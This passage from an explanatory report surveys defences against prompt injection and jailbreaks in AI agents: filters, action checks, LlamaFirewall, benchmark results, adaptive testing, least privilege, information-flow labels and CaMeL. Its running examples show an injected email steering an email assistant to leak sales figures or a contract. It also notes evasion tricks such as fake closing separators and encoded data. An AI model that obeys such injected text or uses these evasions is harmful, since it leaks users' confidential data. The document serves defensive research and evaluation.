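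*ActGuard* (2026) makes the same objection to indiscriminate cleaning and describes a more selective method. The system waits until the agent proposes an action that looks out of place, then searches the earlier tool results for text connected with that action. If it confirms an injection, it removes only that passage. In the example, a proposed search for sales figures would lead the system to find and remove the added paragraph but keep the check-in advice.

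*Indirect Prompt Injections* describes a pair of filters, one that cleans tool results and one that limits what the agent sends to its tools. Together they achieved the lowest attack success rate, or zero, on four public benchmarks. The paper also reports flawed success measures and software bugs in those benchmarks, so these scores are weaker evidence than they appear.

### Marking text as untrusted

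Marking keeps the whole email but makes it clearer to the model that the email is material to read, not instructions to follow. The simplest version puts separators around retrieved text. Spotlighting, a method from Microsoft researchers, can also alter the text, for example by inserting a special character between words, so that every part looks different from the user's request. Other systems change the separators each time, because an attacker who knows them could write a fake closing separator and make the rest of an email appear to come from the user.

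These methods mark text without detecting injected instructions, so the model would receive the travel agency's paragraph with its marks and might still follow it. Ye and colleagues found that models often infer a text's source from its style, which suggests why separators alone may not be enough. But marking adds little overhead, and it preserves the flight number and the check-in advice.

A related method, the sandwich defence, repeats the user's task after the retrieved text, so the model reads the request for the flight number last. This may help if the injection works by distracting the model, but it doesn't remove the conflicting request.

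### Comparing the next action with the user's task

An action check examines what the agent is about to do. After reading the travel agency's email, the assistant might propose a tool call to search the mailbox for sales figures. A checker with access to the employee's request can detect that this search doesn't help find or forward a flight number, and stop it before the assistant has anything confidential to send. The checker doesn't have to recognise the paragraph that caused the search.

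Task Shield uses a language model to judge whether each of an agent's steps serves the user's goal. Melon runs the agent a second time with the user's task hidden. For example, an employee might ask the agent to forward a flight number, and an email the agent reads might contain an instruction to search for sales figures. If the agent still tries to search for sales figures in the second run, the email probably caused the search. If it no longer tries to forward the flight number, the employee's request probably caused that step.

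Both methods need extra model calls and have trouble with vague requests. If the employee had said "sort out my travel emails", answering the travel agency's question about a discount might seem to be part of the job.

A more basic weakness appears if the attacker only changes the flight number. The assistant then sends the false number to the partner, as the employee asked, and the partner goes to meet the wrong plane. Wang and colleagues point out that the usual account of prompt injection, in which data acts as an instruction, doesn't cover this case, because the false number remains data throughout. To catch it, a checker would have to know that the number was wrong, perhaps by comparing it with the airline's records.

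### Checking what leaves the system

An outgoing check examines the content and destination of everything the agent sends. If the travel agency's request got past all the other filters, this check would find sales figures in an email to someone outside the company. It might recognise the figures by a confidentiality label or their resemblance to the company's financial reports. The destination alone would be weaker evidence, since the partner's address is also outside the company.

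The second filter in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, called a minimizer, edits the agent's request to a tool to remove information the tool doesn't need. If an assistant attached a sales report when sending a flight number, the minimizer could remove the report and let the rest through. It may also remove something useful if it misjudges what the task requires.

An agent can leak data through channels other than email. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) explains that each tool in an agentic browser transfers data between zones with different levels of trust. Even fetching a web page can send data out in the requested address, so an outgoing check has to examine every address the agent requests or displays. An attacker may also evade the check by encoding the data or splitting it across several requests, which is one reason to add fixed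 limits on where an agent can send anything.

An outgoing check would do nothing about the altered flight number, since the assistant sends no confidential data and uses the correct address.

### LlamaFirewall

Meta combined several of these methods in an open-source system for agents in April 2025, and many later papers compare their results with Meta's. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis et al., 2025) describes the system's three components. PromptGuard 2 is a classifier with 86 million parameters that scans text from users and tools. AlignmentCheck is a language model that compares the agent's reasoning and actions with the user's original request. CodeShield looks for security flaws in code the agent writes.

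Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components* assigns different attacks to PromptGuard and AlignmentCheck. PromptGuard looks for wording typical of jailbreaks, even in retrieved text. Only AlignmentCheck is meant to catch injections that simply give the agent a new goal. PromptGuard would therefore probably let the travel agency's email through, and AlignmentCheck would have to detect when the assistant turned from the flight to the sales figures.

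Chennabasappa and colleagues tested PromptGuard and AlignmentCheck on the AgentDojo benchmark and reported that together they reduced the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.75%. *IPIGuard* (2025) describes AgentDojo as having 97 tasks set in simulated workplace, travel, banking and Slack accounts, some requiring as many as 18 tool calls. Combining the tasks with injected goals gives 629 test cases.

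AlignmentCheck accounted for most of the reduction in successful attacks. By itself it reduced the attack success rate to 2.9%, according to Vaughan (2026) in *LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI*. The full system stopped about nine in ten attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but it also reduced the share of tasks that agents completed from 47.7% to 42.7%, or by about a tenth.

*Cybersecurity for Agents* reports that AlignmentCheck detected 83% of attacks on a private Meta dataset, with a false positive rate of 2.5%. That false positive rate would be a serious problem in ordinary use. If one task in 10,000 contained an injection, AlignmentCheck would stop about 300 harmless tasks for every attack it caught. Its developers called it "still experimental", although Meta was already using LlamaFirewall in production.

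PromptGuard detected 97.5% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate on another private dataset. Detection rates were much lower in later tests on indirect injections and attacks through tools. Promptfoo's *LLM Guardrail Benchmark Lies* reports rates as low as 7–37% for PromptGuard 2 and Llama Guard 3. One reason is that PromptGuard receives plain text with no marking of which parts came from a tool. It would get the same input whether the employee or the travel agency had written the request.

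Customers of hosted models can't always fully reproduce Meta's AlignmentCheck, because it reads the agent's reasoning and some providers return only a summary of that reasoning. A customer can still compare the agent's tool calls with the user's request, but may detect a change of goal later than AlignmentCheck would.

### Published results for browsing and email agents

Developers differ widely in what they publish about prompt injection. VentureBeat compared their safety documents in spring 2026. Anthropic's covered four kinds of agent work and, for some, showed how attack success rates rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI's document for GPT-5.5 gave one score, from an internal test of known attacks on connectors, which link a model to services such as email. Google's documents for its Gemini 3 models contained no injection results. The comparison did not cover Microsoft.

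Anthropic's announcement *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes a browser agent that can read and answer email using the user's own logins. The agent has two filters in addition to the model's training. Activation probes scan web pages and emails. When they detect injected instructions, the system warns Claude to be suspicious of the text and, if necessary, to ask the user before acting. A separate classifier compares each proposed action with the user's request and blocks actions that don't match.

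The probe might add a warning to the travel agency's email without removing anything, so Claude would still have the flight number if the alarm was false. If Claude tried to look for the sales figures despite the warning, the action classifier could still stop it.

No attack in Anthropic's original injection test succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, even without the filters. Because the test could no longer distinguish between these models, the company replaced it with stronger attacks from professional testers. The table shows how often those attacks succeeded when they reached the model.

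| Model | No added filters | With filters |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7% (probes only, as of November 2025) |
| Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% (newer probes and action classifier) |
| Sonnet 5 | Not stated | 0% (newer probes and action classifier) |
| Fable 5 | Not stated | 0.3% (newer probes and action classifier) |

The 2025 probes stopped only about one in twenty of the attacks that would otherwise have worked on Opus 4.5. Without filters, the drop in successful attacks from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5 was much larger, so most of the improvement seems to come from the model. The newer filters stopped the attacks that still worked on Opus 5, but the figures don't show whether the probes or the action classifier stopped them. All the successful attacks on Fable 5 were in scenarios that Anthropic considered low-severity.

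Anthropic gives no false positive rate for the action classifier, so a customer can't tell how often it blocks an action the user wanted. This omission matters more now that Claude can act in the browser without asking for approval each time.

Other tests of Opus 5 also show a large improvement. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on browser agents failed in all 129 scenarios described in Anthropic's safety document. Even if attacks could succeed in 2% of all such scenarios, there would be about a 7% chance of seeing no successes in a test of 129. In a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. This result is consistent with OpenAI's statement in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

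### Filtering on a shared chatbot platform

Small businesses rarely have anyone to choose and maintain these filters, so a hosted service can do it for them. Xie and colleagues describe one such service in their January 2026 case study. Each business uploads its documents and sets up a customer-service chatbot without writing code. The service removes obvious personal information from the documents, keeps each business's data separate, and screens questions and retrieved text before they reach the model.

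The screening has two parts. The first is a set of instructions in the system prompt that tell the model to treat the customer's text as untrusted and to refuse attempts to change its role, extract hidden information or force a particular output. The second is GenTel-Shield, a trained injection detector that works with any model and that the researchers used without changes.

The sports retailer's chatbot received 250 genuine customer questions as well as the 250 injection attempts. The counts below are calculated from the percentages reported for three models.

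| Defence | Attacks intercepted (of 250) | Harmless questions flagged (of 250) |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 1–3 | 0 |
| Defensive instructions | 249–250 | 0 |
| GenTel-Shield | 204 | 1 |
| Both | 250 | 1 |

Adding GenTel-Shield to the instructions caught at most one more attack and flagged one harmless question. Xie and colleagues still favour using both, because they refined the instructions by hand against known attacks, and the instructions may work less well for another business or a new kind of attack. Their argument is reasonable, but this test doesn't show that GenTel-Shield would catch what the instructions then missed. It missed 46 of the attacks in this test, even though they came from the study that introduced it.

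The defensive instructions added only 3–7% to response times on the platform. The researchers didn't report the delay from GenTel-Shield.

A shop's chatbot is also easier to protect than an email assistant. Customers have little reason to give the chatbot new rules or ask it to use tools, so a filter can treat such requests as suspicious. An email assistant is meant to carry out requests, and its user's mailbox contains many requests from other people. The instructions in the test were for judging what customers typed, so the results provide little evidence about injections hidden in the retailer's own documents.

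### When a defence blocks what the agent needs

According to Wang and colleagues, defences that suppress retrieved text score well in existing tests because the user's request completely specifies every task in the five main benchmarks. They judged that, without human help, 34 of the 41 defences they reviewed could not support tasks in which the next step depends on what the agent reads.

They built AgentPI to test this. It has 200 cases across banking, travel, workplace and Slack tasks, with 66 simulated tools and five kinds of attack:

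- The attacker gets the agent to use a different tool, as in the search for sales figures.
- The attacker changes a detail the agent has to copy, such as the flight number.
- The attacker gives a false answer to a condition. For example, the employee asks the assistant to book a taxi only if the flight is late, and an email falsely reports a delay.
- The attacker corrupts a comparison or calculation, such as finding the cheapest of several fares.
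- The attacker abuses permission the user has given, for example when the employee tells the assistant to follow the travel agency's instructions.

The researchers tested eight defences. Four changed the text by adding separators or instructions, repeating the task or rewording the input. These four had little effect on response time or the agent's usefulness, but they gave little protection.

The other four defences restricted or checked the agent's actions. Melon and Progent, which enforces rules about tool use, stopped almost all attacks that changed the tool or abused the user's permission. Both did little better than no defence when the attacker changed a detail, a condition or a calculation. In those cases the agent used a permitted tool for an apparently proper purpose, as it would with the altered flight number.

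| Defence | Response time compared with no defence | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Four text methods | 94–105% | Little protection |
| Melon | 192% | Extra model runs |
| Task Shield | 311% | Extra model runs |
| Progent | 79% | Completed fewer than 30% of tasks when nobody was attacking |

Progent was faster than the undefended agent because it often stopped the task early. An employee who asked for a flight number would get a quick refusal instead. A buyer who looked only at attack success and speed might choose Progent without realizing that its speed came from unfinished tasks.

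Wang and colleagues conclude that none of the defences combined high trustworthiness, high utility and low delay. They define trustworthiness as both security and a clear explanation of why the defence acted. The result is convincing for the defences they tested, but they used only GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. A better model might complete more tasks under the same restrictions, and Anthropic's results suggest that it would also resist more attacks before any filter acted. AgentPI has only ten cases for each kind of attack in each setting, so small differences between defences mean little.

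*ARGUS* (2026) introduces a later benchmark, AgentLure, that also uses tasks in which the agent must act on what it reads. Four people who use agents for more than 20 hours a week wrote its tasks and attacks. It gives each defence a single score:

*EDS = (1 − ASR) × U*

Here *ASR* is the attack success rate and *U* is the share of tasks the agent completes when there is no attack. A defence that blocks everything scores zero. As a rough illustration, LlamaFirewall's AgentDojo results would raise the score from 0.39 to 0.42. The increase is small because the agent completes fewer tasks, which cancels out most of the gain from the large fall in attack success.

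## How filters perform under testing

An attack success rate depends as much on the attacker as on the defence. A filter that stops 99% of the attacks in a public list may fail within hours against an attacker who can see its responses. Published scores mean little unless you know who was attacking, how many attempts they had and what counted as a success.

### Four kinds of test

The easiest test runs a fixed list of known attacks through a defence and counts how many work. Anyone can repeat it, and every defence faces the same attacks, so it works well for noticing when a filter has become worse after an update. It can't show how the defence would handle an attack that isn't on the list. A published list also becomes less useful once developers have trained on it, even unintentionally. Gray Swan publishes a record of safety tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, but keeps the benchmark items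 private so that they stay out of training data.

Tests with an adaptive attacker are more realistic. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two senses in which researchers use "adaptive". A defence-adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and plans around it. An iterative-adaptive attacker revises the attack after seeing the result of each attempt. In automated versions, one language model often rewrites the attack while another judges how close the last attempt came to succeeding. This can take hundreds of attempts per task, so He and colleagues ran such attacks on only 40 tasks.

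Paid human testers can think of approaches that a program wouldn't try. Their results depend on the prize, the time allowed and the rules. If nobody succeeds, the defence may be strong, or the prize may have been too small to attract the best people. One version of Anthropic's filter withstood its bounty programme, but outside experts then broke it with automated tools.

Live traffic gives the most realistic false positive rate, because no test set quite matches what users send. It does not reliably show how many attacks a filter misses, because nobody knows the true number. In the earlier example of a service with 10 million exchanges, the filter missed 50 attacks. Someone reading unflagged exchanges at random would have to read about 200,000 to find each missed attack, which would take about 6,600 hours at two minutes per exchange. When a company reports how many attacks its filter blocked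 last month, that count leaves out the attacks it didn't notice.

### What a 1% success rate can hide

A filter's test score is an average over a list of attacks, but an attacker needs only the best attack on the list. If a filter lets through 1% of 1,000 attacks, each attack might work about once in a hundred tries, or ten might work every time and the other 990 never. In the second case, anyone who finds one of the ten can get past the filter at will.

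The average also depends on which other attacks are on the list. Adding another 1,000 old attacks that every filter stops would halve the rate to 0.5% without making anyone safer.

Persistence helps even if all the attacks are equally weak. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting past a filter, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 100 attempts and 99% after 460. Real attempts aren't independent, so an attacker will do worse than these figures if they keep repeating a failed idea and better if they learn from each refusal.

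In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported that adaptive attacks beat most of 12 published defences more than 90% of the time. CAISI also concluded from its experiments on hijacked agents that evaluations need to be adaptive, even as new systems handle known attacks.

The value of a test also depends on where its attacks came from. In the contest run by Dziemian and colleagues, attacks that had beaten the most resistant models also worked on other models 44–81% of the time, while attacks that had beaten weak models rarely worked on stronger ones. A company could therefore learn almost nothing from testing a strong model with attacks collected from weak ones, even if it used thousands of them.

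### FAR.AI's comparison of four hosted models

In July 2026, FAR.AI published a comparison that tested four companies' flagship models against the same fixed set of attacks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the 67 building blocks for these attacks, mostly adapted from public jailbreaks. Twenty-three can carry a harmful request by themselves, while the rest strengthen the attack, disguise its text or follow up on the model's first answer. The blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways.

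Software chose 1,000 of those combinations at random, and an experienced tester put together another 500 by hand. The researchers had 360 harmful requests to use with the combinations, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Half the requests were openly malicious, and the other half were technical questions that stated no bad intent but had little legitimate use.

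An attack counted as a universal jailbreak for a model if it succeeded on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%) in any one domain. Trying every attack on every request would have cost too much, so each attack started with eight requests per domain. It had to work on at least half of the requests at each stage to go on to another 24 and then to all 72. Anthropic's bounty programmes required success on all eight test questions, so the two organisations' counts aren't comparable.

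| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimated the cost at only $24 in hacking, Grok's weakest domain. These figures assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. They are useful for ranking the models, but they aren't what an ordinary criminal would pay.

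More than three-quarters of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, though the expert had not tailored them to any particular model. Against Grok and Gemini, the expert's attacks did best in the same domains as random attacks. Timm and colleagues take this to mean that the expert made better use of weaknesses that random search had already exposed, but did not find new kinds.

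If none of 1,000 random attacks works, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. The 67 blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so at that rate some 300,000 combinations would be universal jailbreaks. The $14,000 figure is similarly a lower limit. It estimates the least an attacker would probably have to spend to find a universal jailbreak with this method, if one exists.

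The automatic graders also undercounted successful attacks. When people checked 600 responses, they found that the graders had wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes but had missed 23.6% of the real successes. If the misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on 90% of a domain's requests would score about 69% and would not count as universal. The graders did worst in biology, where they missed a third of successful attacks. This weakens one of the more encouraging results, that the expert's attacks included ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3.

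Grading errors are unlikely to explain the gap between the two pairs of models because the gap is so large. The earlier Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also had no universal jailbreaks in the same test.

The biggest limit on the results is that FAR.AI excluded attacks that adapt to their target. Every attack used a prompt written in advance, sometimes with a scripted follow-up, and no program revised it after a refusal. Timm and colleagues left adaptive attacks for a later edition because they cost much more to run. They acknowledge that these attacks can work especially well on the best-defended models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The UK's AI Security Institute did find a limited jailbreak for Fable 5 using automated methods.

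FAR.AI therefore presents the test as a minimum standard. A model that fails it is open to attacks that other companies already know how to stop, so the poor results for Grok and Gemini are strong evidence that their defenses are weak. A pass is weaker evidence that a model's defenses are good, because the test covers only easy attacks and only chat. A model such as GLM-5.2 may refuse malicious questions but still carry out harmful work as an agent.

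### Newer models

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released newer models since July. Gray Swan measures the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards, using jailbreaks of one or more turns. The table gives its mid-November 2026 results for three models.

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
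| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These rates don't contradict FAR.AI's zero for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, because getting one answer is much easier than finding an attack that works on three-quarters of a domain. But by the formula above, 50 independent attempts, each with a 1.4% chance of success, would have about an even chance of producing at least one success.

Gray Swan also runs public contests and has paid out more than $1 million in prizes. In the latest contest, held from 16 to 27 November 2026, people attacked 24 models. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, a nearly fortyfold difference.

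### From ten minutes to seven hours

When every system eventually fails, the time it takes to break one can be more informative than an attack's success rate. By December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed about 40 times as long to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the newer model. Once found, the jailbreaks worked about equally well.

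In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, a researcher at the institute, reports that the time needed to find a jailbreak rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. Davies also reports that a jailbreak took 5 hours for biological misuse but only 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

More capable models aren't necessarily safer. Davies found that scores on capability benchmarks explained less than 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks, and attributes improved resistance to the engineering work that companies put into safeguards. Dziemian and colleagues similarly concluded that a model's family and training mattered more than its capability in resisting prompt injection. FAR.AI's results are consistent with this, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been developing layered defences for more than a year before testing found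 no universal jailbreak in their models.

Hours of expert work are an imperfect measure of how hard a model is to jailbreak. Testers learn new methods over time, so a model that took 7 hours in 2025 might have taken longer with 2024 methods, and the real improvement could be larger than the measured improvement. Still, 7 hours is one working day, which may discourage a curious amateur but wouldn't stop an organised group, which has to find the jailbreak only once. AISI also cautions that its tests measure whether a model complies, not whether the answer is accurate or a novice could use it.

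### More training attacks, weaker agents

Developers use attack testing, or red-teaming, to improve their defences as well as to measure them. A program attacks the model, and the developer then trains the model on every attack that works. In November 2026, He and colleagues reported that programs that found more attacks often did not produce stronger models.

Two published attack programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, injected instructions into 560 simulated agent tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, PISmith found at least one working attack for 69% of the tasks and 7,132 working attacks in total. RL-Hammer found at least one for 33% of the tasks and 4,282 in total. The totals were much closer against Llama 3.1 8B, at 1,783 for PISmith and 1,671 for RL-Hammer.

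The researchers then trained each model on each collection in two ways. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. Imitation trained it to take the same actions on poisoned data as the original model had taken on clean data. They tested the trained models on 40 AgentDojo tasks, with one fixed attack and two adaptive ones that were not used in training. The table shows how many tasks the most successful attack hijacked.

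| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

PISmith's larger collection gave the worse result in three cases out of four, but only one gap, 19 against 11, is large, and the others are one or two tasks. Even the large gap would arise by chance roughly one time in ten if the two collections were equally good. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*, adds that the researchers chose these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them, so the rates are a poor guide to an average task. The study is good evidence that a bigger collection doesn't guarantee a stronger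 model, but much weaker evidence that extra attacks do harm.

He and colleagues suspect that the programs kept finding the same attack. Once a program finds a trick that works, such as pretending that the user's task is already finished, it scores higher by repeating the trick on new tasks than by looking for another. Both programs have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had found that it could satisfy such a measure by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

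To test this explanation, the researchers used language models to describe how each successful attack had redirected the agent and to group the descriptions into a smaller set of strategies. Another language model scored, from 0 to 1, how well those strategies accounted for attacks from a separate source. For Qwen3-4B, the score for RL-Hammer's strategies levelled off at about 0.2, and the score for PISmith's stopped improving after the first two of nine rounds. By this measure, thousands of later successes added almost nothing new, though the measure relies on a model's judgment and on one family of unseen attacks.

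The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, gives the attack program an extra reward when an attack succeeds by a strategy not yet in the collection. Its score reached about 0.6. According to Zorz, fixed attacks worked less than 0.5% of the time on the small models trained this way. Attackers that could rewrite their injections about 250 times still hijacked up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. A vendor could accurately cite either figure. The two tests used different tasks, so the attackers' ability to adapt may not explain the whole difference.

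Some of the training also made the agents much less useful. After imitation training on RL-Hammer's attacks, Llama 3.1 8B was among the hardest agents to hijack, but it completed only 15% of ordinary tasks, down from 40%. With PIPETTE, Qwen3-4B completed 65%, up from 62% before any training.

These experiments trained the agent's own model, but a trained filter could have the same problem, because it also learns from a collection of attacks. If its developer reports training on a million examples, a buyer should ask how many different attack strategies those examples cover.

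### Comparing models on prompt injection

Tests of prompt injection involve more variables than tests of jailbreaks. The result can depend on the model, the tools, the user's task and where the injection appears, and two tests often differ in all of them. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) sets out a method, based on a study of 14 models, that combines adaptive attacks with isolated variables. Isolating a variable means changing it while holding the rest constant, so that a difference in the results has only one likely cause.

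Testing with an adaptive attacker can favour some models over others. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, placed injections in 85 recorded sessions of coding and personal agents. Each injection had to be somewhere an outsider could realistically write. The test replayed the session on a new model from that point and checked whether the model took the action the attacker wanted.

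The report advises caution when comparing different models' scores because Gray Swan had trained Shade against Claude models. Shade may therefore be better at attacking Claude than other companies' models, which would make those models look safer than they are. Replaying a session that another model began can also cause odd behaviour unrelated to the attack. A fixed list of attacks tests every model in the same way but may be too easy for all of them, while an adaptive attacker is harder to beat but may be harder on some models than on others. A fair comparison would require training a separate attacker against each model with the same budget, which few testers can afford.

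### What testers of hosted systems cannot see

FAR.AI tested each model through its developer's API, as an ordinary customer would. An API may report that a filter stopped a request, but it doesn't reveal the filter's score, how close the attack came, or whether the model would have refused anyway. Timm and colleagues credit layered defences for the two strongest results, which is plausible given what the companies have published, but their test measured each system as a whole and couldn't show what any one layer contributed.

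Outsiders also can't tell when a filter has changed. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in the week of 13 July 2026 and found no universal biology jailbreaks. Anthropic narrowed the model's biology filter in August, so that result is evidence about the old filter. The new one may be just as hard to beat, but the July test can't establish that.

A test that counts harmful answers also doesn't measure whether the provider would cut off the account. FAR.AI sent several hundred thousand prompts, and a provider might cut off an unknown customer who asked that many questions about weapons. Losing the account would make the search more expensive than FAR.AI estimates, though an attacker could spread the prompts over several accounts. The results may also not apply to customers of a cloud company or a router, who may get different filters or even a different model. The vendor of an email assistant would learn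 more by testing its own product through the route its customers use.

Published results also leave out jailbreaks that researchers find but don't disclose. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (August 2026), Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which gave the companies an unredacted copy of its findings before publication. A researcher without those contacts may say nothing, and the jailbreak then keeps working.

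## Limiting the damage when a filter misses an attack

A hijacked agent can do only what its tools and accounts allow. If an email assistant's account has no permission to delete messages, a stranger's email can't make it delete one, even if the model tries to follow the email's instructions. The National Cyber Security Centre views prompt injection as a permanent risk. Organisations that accept this view can reduce the harm by restricting the agent, even when they don't recognise the attack.

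### Giving the agent less to misuse

Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access its task requires. Six cyber agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) made it central to their joint guidance on AI agents, published on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026).

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes a purchasing agent with broad access to a company's finances, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises a minor tool that the agent uses can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every action. With narrower permissions, the same compromise would have let the attacker do much less.

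The agencies recommend checking an agent's permissions at every request, since an approval granted at start-up may be out of date by the time the agent uses it. They also recommend credentials that expire when a job ends, and separate agents for reading and acting. They cite an email assistant that can write to any inbox as one example of excessive permission.

Their broadest advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated this to individuals in August after an agent behaved unexpectedly. Taken strictly, this advice would rule out an assistant for most business mailboxes, because they contain contracts and personal data.

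Least privilege can't remove access that the task needs. An assistant that reads and sends email has enough permission to leak the mailbox's contents, so the organisation also has to limit where data can go. Its mail server could reject messages from the assistant to unapproved outside addresses, and its network could block web requests to unlisted sites. These limits work however the attacker words the injection, but they also stop the assistant from answering a new customer, and someone has to maintain them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing, which isolates an agent's tools, as safe but "high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring.

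### Labels that record where data came from

Unlike a list of approved addresses, information-flow control takes into account what the agent is sending and what led it to send it. Software outside the model labels each piece of data, carries the labels forward as the agent uses the data, and checks them before running a tool call.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use two labels. One marks data as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists who may read it. When an agent combines two pieces of data, *x* and *y*, the result is untrusted if either piece was. Only people allowed to read both may read the result:

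*R(x, y) = R(x) ∩ R(y)*

Two rules then apply to tool calls:

- **Integrity:** a call with serious consequences may run only if everything that influenced it is trusted.
- **Confidentiality:** data *d* may go to a set of recipients *P* only if all of them may read it, or *P ⊆ R(d)*.

Suppose the employee asks the hosted email assistant to summarise the morning's emails and send the summary to a manager. In one email, a stranger asks the assistant to forward a supplier contract to an outside address for an audit. The filters miss the attack, and the model finds the contract and produces a tool call to send it.

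| Item | Trust label | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| Stranger's email | Untrusted | The stranger and the employee |
| Contract | Trusted | The employee, the manager and the company's lawyer |
| Call to send the contract | Untrusted | The employee |

The software labelled the stranger's email as untrusted when the mail tool returned it. The model read that email before producing the call, so the call is untrusted too, and the integrity rule blocks it. The confidentiality rule would also block it, because the outside address is not on the contract's list of readers. Neither rule depends on any explanation the model gave of the audit, even a convincing one. The vendor's software never passes the call to the mail provider, so the contract is not sent.

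The two rules cover different harms. The confidentiality rule wouldn't stop a stranger from making the assistant delete a file, because deletion sends no data to anyone. The integrity rule wouldn't stop the employee from deliberately sending the contract outside the company, which may be a normal part of the job. *Flowsh* (2026) describes a looser policy that requires a call to satisfy only one of the rules. Data can then reach someone who isn't on the list, but only if no untrusted text influenced the decision to send it.

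The integrity rule also blocks the employee's own summary. Once the model has read the stranger's email, every later call is untrusted, including the one to the manager. When Costa and colleagues added such rules to an ordinary agent, the rules stopped every attack in the AgentDojo benchmark. But the agent's success rate on harmless banking tasks fell from 98.8% to 37.5%, and on Slack tasks from 93.3% to 20%.

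### CaMeL plans before it reads

Google DeepMind researchers introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL limits the damage from a missed attack by choosing the agent's actions before any model reads untrusted text. Willison (2025) explains how it works in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*.

CaMeL uses two models. The "privileged" model sees the user's request but none of the emails, and turns the request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. For the employee's request, the program would have three steps:

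1. Fetch the morning's emails.
2. Ask the "quarantined" model to summarise them.
3. Send the summary to the manager.

The quarantined model reads the emails but has no tools. The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and passes data between the steps. The stranger's email may fool the quarantined model, but that model can only return text for the summary, so it can't add a step that sends the contract. The program can still send the summary to the manager, because that step came from the employee's request alone.

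Willison proposed the two-model arrangement in 2023, and the DeepMind researchers later found a weakness in it. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, so anyone who can alter the notes can redirect the document without changing the plan.

CaMeL closes this gap with labels called capabilities. The interpreter uses them to record which data each value came from and who may read it, so the label on Bob's address shows that it came from the notes. If the rule for sending email requires a trusted recipient and the address isn't on a trusted list, the system can ask the user before sending.

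*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore et al., 2026) reports the DeepMind team's results for CaMeL. Under attack, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent.

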